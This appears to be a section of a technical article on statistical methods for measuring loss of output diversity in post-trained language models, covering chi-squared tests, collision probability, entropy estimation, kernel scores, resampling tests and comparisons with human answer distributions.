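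### Naming the features

The most direct way to get a few meaningful bins is to define them by the features of interest. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* does this with a story's emotional arc and opening. Six types of arc and five types of opening, for example, would give 30 bins, which a few hundred stories could fill reasonably well. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that annotators' unstated preferences for certain patterns enter the reward and training then amplifies them. If so, the patterns most worth testing are the ones annotators tend to like.

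*Narrative Flattening* (2026) labels theme, emotion and style in stories from four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, and reports that post-training reduces variation in all three. It objects that embedding distances do not specify which properties of a story are worth preserving.

A single histogram of ten features with five values each would again need 9.8 million cells, but ten separate tests need only 50 bins in total. The Bonferroni correction lowers the false-positive rate for each test to 0.5%, which raises the threshold on 4 degrees of freedom from 9.5 to 14.9. If the aligned model stopped using two of five equally common settings, the statistic for that feature would rise by about 100 with 200 stories from each model. Separate tests would miss a change in how the features combine, for example if all the sad stories were set at the seaside but sad stories and seaside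 stories were each as common as before.

The choice of bins determines which kind of diversity the test measures. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can change in opposite directions in the same stories. Sorting those stories by phrasing could give a significant result because the aligned model's phrasing had become more varied, while sorting them by subject could give one because its subjects had become less varied.

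## Does a significant difference show that diversity fell?

A significant chi-squared test shows that two models spread their outputs differently over the bins. It does not show which model is more varied, because the statistic uses squared gaps between the counts. Swapping the labels "base" and "aligned" reverses the sign of every gap but leaves the squares unchanged. In the story example, the statistic is 44.1 whether the base model or the aligned model wrote the 120 family stories.

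Two models can differ greatly and still be equally diverse. Suppose the base model's counts over four themes are 120, 40, 30 and 10, and the aligned model's are 10, 30, 40 and 120. Both models divide their stories into shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, but the shares belong to different themes. The chi-squared statistic is 189 on 3 degrees of freedom, more than four times as large as in the example where diversity did fall.

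A tiny change also becomes significant if the samples are large enough. Suppose the base model writes about each theme 25% of the time, and the aligned model's shares are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. With 100,000 stories from each, the statistic averages about 43, almost the same as in the original example. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the statistician John Tukey wrote that the effects of any A and B always differ "in some decimal place". He thought researchers should first ask whether they can tell the direction of the difference.

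Dividing the statistic by the total number of outputs removes its dependence on sample size. The original example then scores 0.11 and the tiny change scores 0.0002. But the equally diverse pair scores 0.47, the highest of the three, so the score measures how different the models are, not whether diversity fell.

Biologists who compare communities of microbes treat variety within samples and differences in composition between samples as separate questions. *The Power of Microbiome Studies* uses different scores and tests for each. Its test of composition assumes that the groups are similarly spread out, which would be false if one group had lost diversity.

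### The chance that two outputs match

The collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs from the same model fall in the same bin. If bin $j$ has probability $p_j$, it equals

$$C=\sum_j p_j^2$$

A model that always uses one bin has a collision probability of 1, and a model that uses $k$ bins equally often has a collision probability of $1/k$. The inverse, $1/C$, is therefore an effective number of outputs: the number of equally likely bins that would produce as many matches. To estimate $C$ from a sample of $n$ outputs with $n_j$ in bin $j$, one counts the matching pairs and divides by the number of pairs:

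$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the base model's original counts of 60, 50, 50 and 40, the estimated collision probability is 0.251, or 3.98 effective themes. For the aligned model's counts of 120, 40, 30 and 10, it is 0.422, or 2.37 effective themes. Two stories from the aligned model are therefore 1.68 times as likely to share a theme as two from the base model. Both sides of the equally diverse pair score 0.422, because the collision probability does not depend on which bin has which count.

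This estimate of $C$ is unbiased. Summing the squared sample proportions instead would count each output as a match with itself, which would raise the estimate by $(1-C)/n$ on average. This bias is negligible for 200 stories in four bins, but ten stories on ten different themes would give an estimate of 0.1, however many themes the model could produce.

Ecologists know $1-C$ as a version of Simpson's index. Grabchak, Marcon and colleagues (2017), in *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity*, compared two one-hectare plots of rainforest in French Guiana. They observed 147 tree species in one and 149 in the other, but the effective numbers of species were 39 and 46. The confidence interval for the difference in the index excluded zero, so they could conclude that the second plot was more diverse, not just that the plots differed.

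The number of outputs needed to estimate $C$ grows slowly with the number of bins. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* (Skórski, 2026) proves that counting matching pairs estimates the logarithm of the effective number about as efficiently as any method can. In the worst case, the required sample grows with $\sqrt{k}$, which is 3,125 for the grid with ten axes. If the model uses only a small part of the grid, the required sample grows with the square root of its effective number of outputs instead. The samples must still contain some collisions, because when every output is different, the estimate of $C$ is zero and the estimated effective number is infinite for both models.

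### Entropy and rare outputs

The exponential of the entropy is another effective number. In the story example it falls from 3.96 to 2.89, a factor of 1.37 instead of 1.68. The drop is smaller because entropy gives more weight to rare themes, and the aligned model still wrote some stories on all four themes.

The two measures can even rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives the same answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,000 others, while a second model picks evenly among ten answers. The first has 63 effective answers by entropy but only 4 by collision probability, while the second has 10 by both. A user who asks twice is more likely to get a repeat from the first model, but a user who asks a thousand times will see far more distinct answers from it.

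*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared the words in human and machine answers to marketing questions. In two sentence-completion tasks, the human answers had the highest entropy but only average scores on Simpson's index. The paper suggests that people used a broad vocabulary but still shared some common associations. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before they see the results, or report both.

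Entropy is harder to estimate from small samples. The usual method puts the sample proportions into the entropy formula, and *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) shows that the result is too low on average, by about $(k-1)/(2n)$ for $k$ possible outcomes when $n$ is large. The bias is larger for the more varied model, so it does not cancel when we compare two models. Suppose a base model uses 100 themes equally often, and post-training reduces them to 10. With 100 stories from each model, the entropy method would give about 57 and 9.6 effective themes, so a tenfold loss would look like a sixfold one. The collision estimate does not have this bias, and the base sample would contain about 50 matching pairs, give or take 7.

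McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this bias in real model answers. They grouped answers to factual questions by meaning and found that entropy estimates from ten answers were lower on average than more precise estimates from 100 answers and their probabilities. They then estimated how many kinds of answer the sample had missed and corrected for them. This correction reduced the mean squared error for all five models on all four sets of questions, and more than halved it on biomedical questions.

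### Similarity instead of bins

Collision probability extends to text that never repeats. For a kernel $k(y,y')$ with values from 0 to 1, the kernel collision is the average similarity of two independent outputs from the same model:

$$C_k=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')$$

If the kernel gives 1 for outputs in the same bin and 0 otherwise, the expected similarity of two independently sampled outputs is the ordinary collision probability. The average similarity over all pairs of separate draws estimates this expected similarity.

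A kernel test already computes these averages, but the MMD adds the two models' averages together, so it is as symmetric as the chi-squared statistic. Subtracting the base model's average from the aligned model's gives the direction of the difference. The same subtraction works for the collision counts in the chi-squared statistic.

Ratios of kernel collisions depend heavily on the kernel. For example, Karouzos and colleagues measured a 62% fall in embedding distance for Think, which is the same change as a 29% rise in the average cosine, from 0.68 to 0.88. If the cosine, which can be negative, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rise is only 12%. All three figures are correct, but ratios based on different kernels are not comparable.

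Some kernel scores also stabilise with fewer samples than others. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, tested the Vendi score on photographs. The score had almost stabilised at 5,000 samples with cosine similarity, but it was still rising at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity values fall rapidly with distance. A related score, RKE, replaces the Vendi score's entropy with a collision-type measure, the inverse of the average squared similarity. Ospanov and Farnia prove that RKE's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for every kernel.

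Nearest-neighbour graphs can also show which sample is narrower. *Cursive* (2026) describes a test that links similar outputs and counts the links within each sample separately. When one sample is more tightly clustered, its count tends to rise above the level expected by chance, while the other sample's count tends to fall below it. Adding the two counts can hide these opposite changes, which is how Henze's test lost its power.

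### How certain is the fall?

A difference in collision probability needs a margin of error. For large samples, *Software for selecting the most informative sets of genomic loci*, which uses the same index to compare ways of classifying bacteria, gives the variance of the estimate as

$$\frac{4}{n}\left[\sum_j \hat p_j^3-\Big(\sum_j \hat p_j^2\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the sample proportion in bin $j$. In the story example, the standard error is 0.005 for the base model and 0.031 for the aligned model. The difference of 0.171 therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.23, and the ratio of 1.68 has one from about 1.45 to 1.95. Grabchak and colleagues warn that such intervals are not valid if a model uses all the bins exactly equally, because the formula then gives a variance of zero.

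Shuffling the model labels would be easier, but it tests whether the two distributions are identical, not whether they are equally diverse. Suppose one model's true shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the other has the same shares in reverse order. Shuffling produces two samples that both resemble the mixture, which has shares of 32.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 32.5%. The difference between the two collision estimates varies only a third as much for this flatter distribution as it does for the real models, so the threshold is far too low. At the 5% level, the test would reject about half the time, and larger samples would not help.

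About half of those rejections would indicate a fall in diversity and half a rise. If the aligned model were very slightly more diverse, nearly a quarter of all such tests would show it as significantly less diverse. *Randomization Inference* calls this a directional error and notes that one can regard it as more serious than an ordinary false positive.

The standard solution is to studentize the statistic by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, recomputing both the difference and the standard error after every shuffle. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) proves that this gives the right false-positive rate in large samples for a wide class of measures, even if the distributions differ. If they are identical, the rate is also right in small samples. Studentizing does not always work, as *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) points out. For example,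 the theory does not cover two models that split 80–20 and 20–80 over two bins, because their mixture is even and the variance formula gives zero.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. Resampling individual answers can give badly wrong results here, because an answer drawn twice counts as a match with itself. If a model wrote 200 different texts, a bootstrap sample of 200 would contain about 100 matching pairs, although the original had none.

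With many prompts, researchers can avoid this by resampling whole prompts. They estimate both models' collision probabilities on each prompt and take the difference. For each bootstrap sample, they draw prompts at random with replacement and average the differences. Each prompt keeps its original answers from both models, so no answer is compared with a copy of itself.

Resampling prompts also gives a more realistic margin of error. Suppose the true difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a study uses 50 prompts with 200 answers from each model. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.029, nearly all of it due to the choice of prompts. If every prompt were as noisy as the story example, treating the 50 prompts as the only ones of interest would give a standard error of about 0.004. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would barely improve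 the estimate for prompts in general.

With one difference per prompt, a researcher can also run a permutation test. Flipping the sign of a prompt's difference is the same as swapping the labels on its two complete sets of answers. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average. According to *Randomization Inference*, this kind of test is exact if the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, and approximately right in large samples even if they are not. A two-sided test needs at least six prompts to reach significance at the 5% level, because with five the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

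### Models that are too varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using a collision ratio, which is the model's collision probability divided by that of the human population. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models from Google and Alibaba. They used questions from three large opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). They prompted each model to choose one of the listed answers as a person from a particular demographic group. They read the answer probabilities directly from the model and compared them with how often two respondents from that group agreed. For code, each model wrote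 32 Python programs per problem, and they used a kernel to score how similar the programs' structures were. The reference was human-written programs that had passed the tests. The table gives the median ratios.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | Code | Code, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
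| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Three of the four models were much too uniform on the surveys. Qwen3.5 4B was too uniform on every survey but too varied on code, so the same model can err in either direction depending on the task.

The figures for code need some caution. The ratios include only valid Python programs, which made up 43% of those from Qwen3.5 2B and 13.5% of those from Qwen3.5 4B. These programs did not have to solve the problem, whereas the human ones did, so some of the models' extra variety may consist of mistakes. The human sample also includes successive versions of a program by the same person, which probably resemble each other. This would make the human programs look less varied, and the models' programs more varied by comparison.

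Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all the survey medians were within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the GSS started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before it came back down. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when Skobelev and colleagues compared the fully trained models with respondents whose answers they had kept out of training.

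Training on too little data can narrow a model. Suppose people choose between two answers equally often, and training on small samples produces a 60–40 split half the time and a 40–60 split the other half. The splits are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random error in the fitted probabilities always raises the average collision probability in this way. Systematic error can raise or lower it, so the total effect can go in either direction.

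Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right diversity. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's, then for any kernel with values from 0 to 1,

$$|C_k(p)-C_k(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The average similarity of a pair of outputs can change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single outputs.

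The bound is useful for short answers. After full training on the surveys, the median divergences were between 0.012 and 0.045, so the bound on the gap was between 0.11 and 0.21. The actual median gaps were 0.03 or less. For long text the bound is usually useless, because divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a text of 100 tokens has a total divergence of 1, which makes the bound 1, and no gap can be larger than that.

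The converse of the theorem is false, because a model's answers can be as diverse as the human answers but distributed differently. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B had a median ratio of 0.99 on the GSS, yet the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey. With 100 model answers and 100 human answers, a chi-squared test would usually detect a difference of that size, but it would be a mistake to call it a loss of diversity.

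### Less diverse than what?

Skobelev and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models. The paper's ratios therefore show how the models compare with people. Measuring the effect of post-training would require a comparison with the pretrained model.

Comparing a model with its earlier version can lead to the opposite judgement from comparing it with humans. When Qwen3.5 2B went from 0.74 to 0.92 on code, it lost roughly a fifth of its effective diversity and became more like the human programmers. Some loss of diversity is an improvement if the pretrained model is too varied. A pretrained model that is already too uniform will still be too uniform after post-training, even if it loses no diversity.

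A comparison with human responses also depends on which people gave them. A model that simulates one demographic group should vary as much as that group does, which may be less than the whole country does.

A researcher can state the right distribution for some prompts without asking anyone, though few people could write one down for stories about families. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) uses prompts of the first kind and measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired distribution. A random integer from 1 to 30 should have a collision probability of 1/30, so a model that answers 17 99% of the time has a collision ratio of about 29. No model can score below 1 against a uniform target, so this comparison can detect too little variety but not too much.

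Even with the right reference, repeated answers are not always a loss to the reader. Dhingra notes that current models tend to combine several perspectives in one answer, which reduces variety between answers. Suppose a base model gives one of three opinions at random, and the aligned model sets out all three every time. The effective number of answers falls from 3 to 1, but someone who asks only once now sees all three opinions. The change does hurt a social scientist who uses the model to simulate a thousand voters, because every simulated voter gives all three opinions instead of one.
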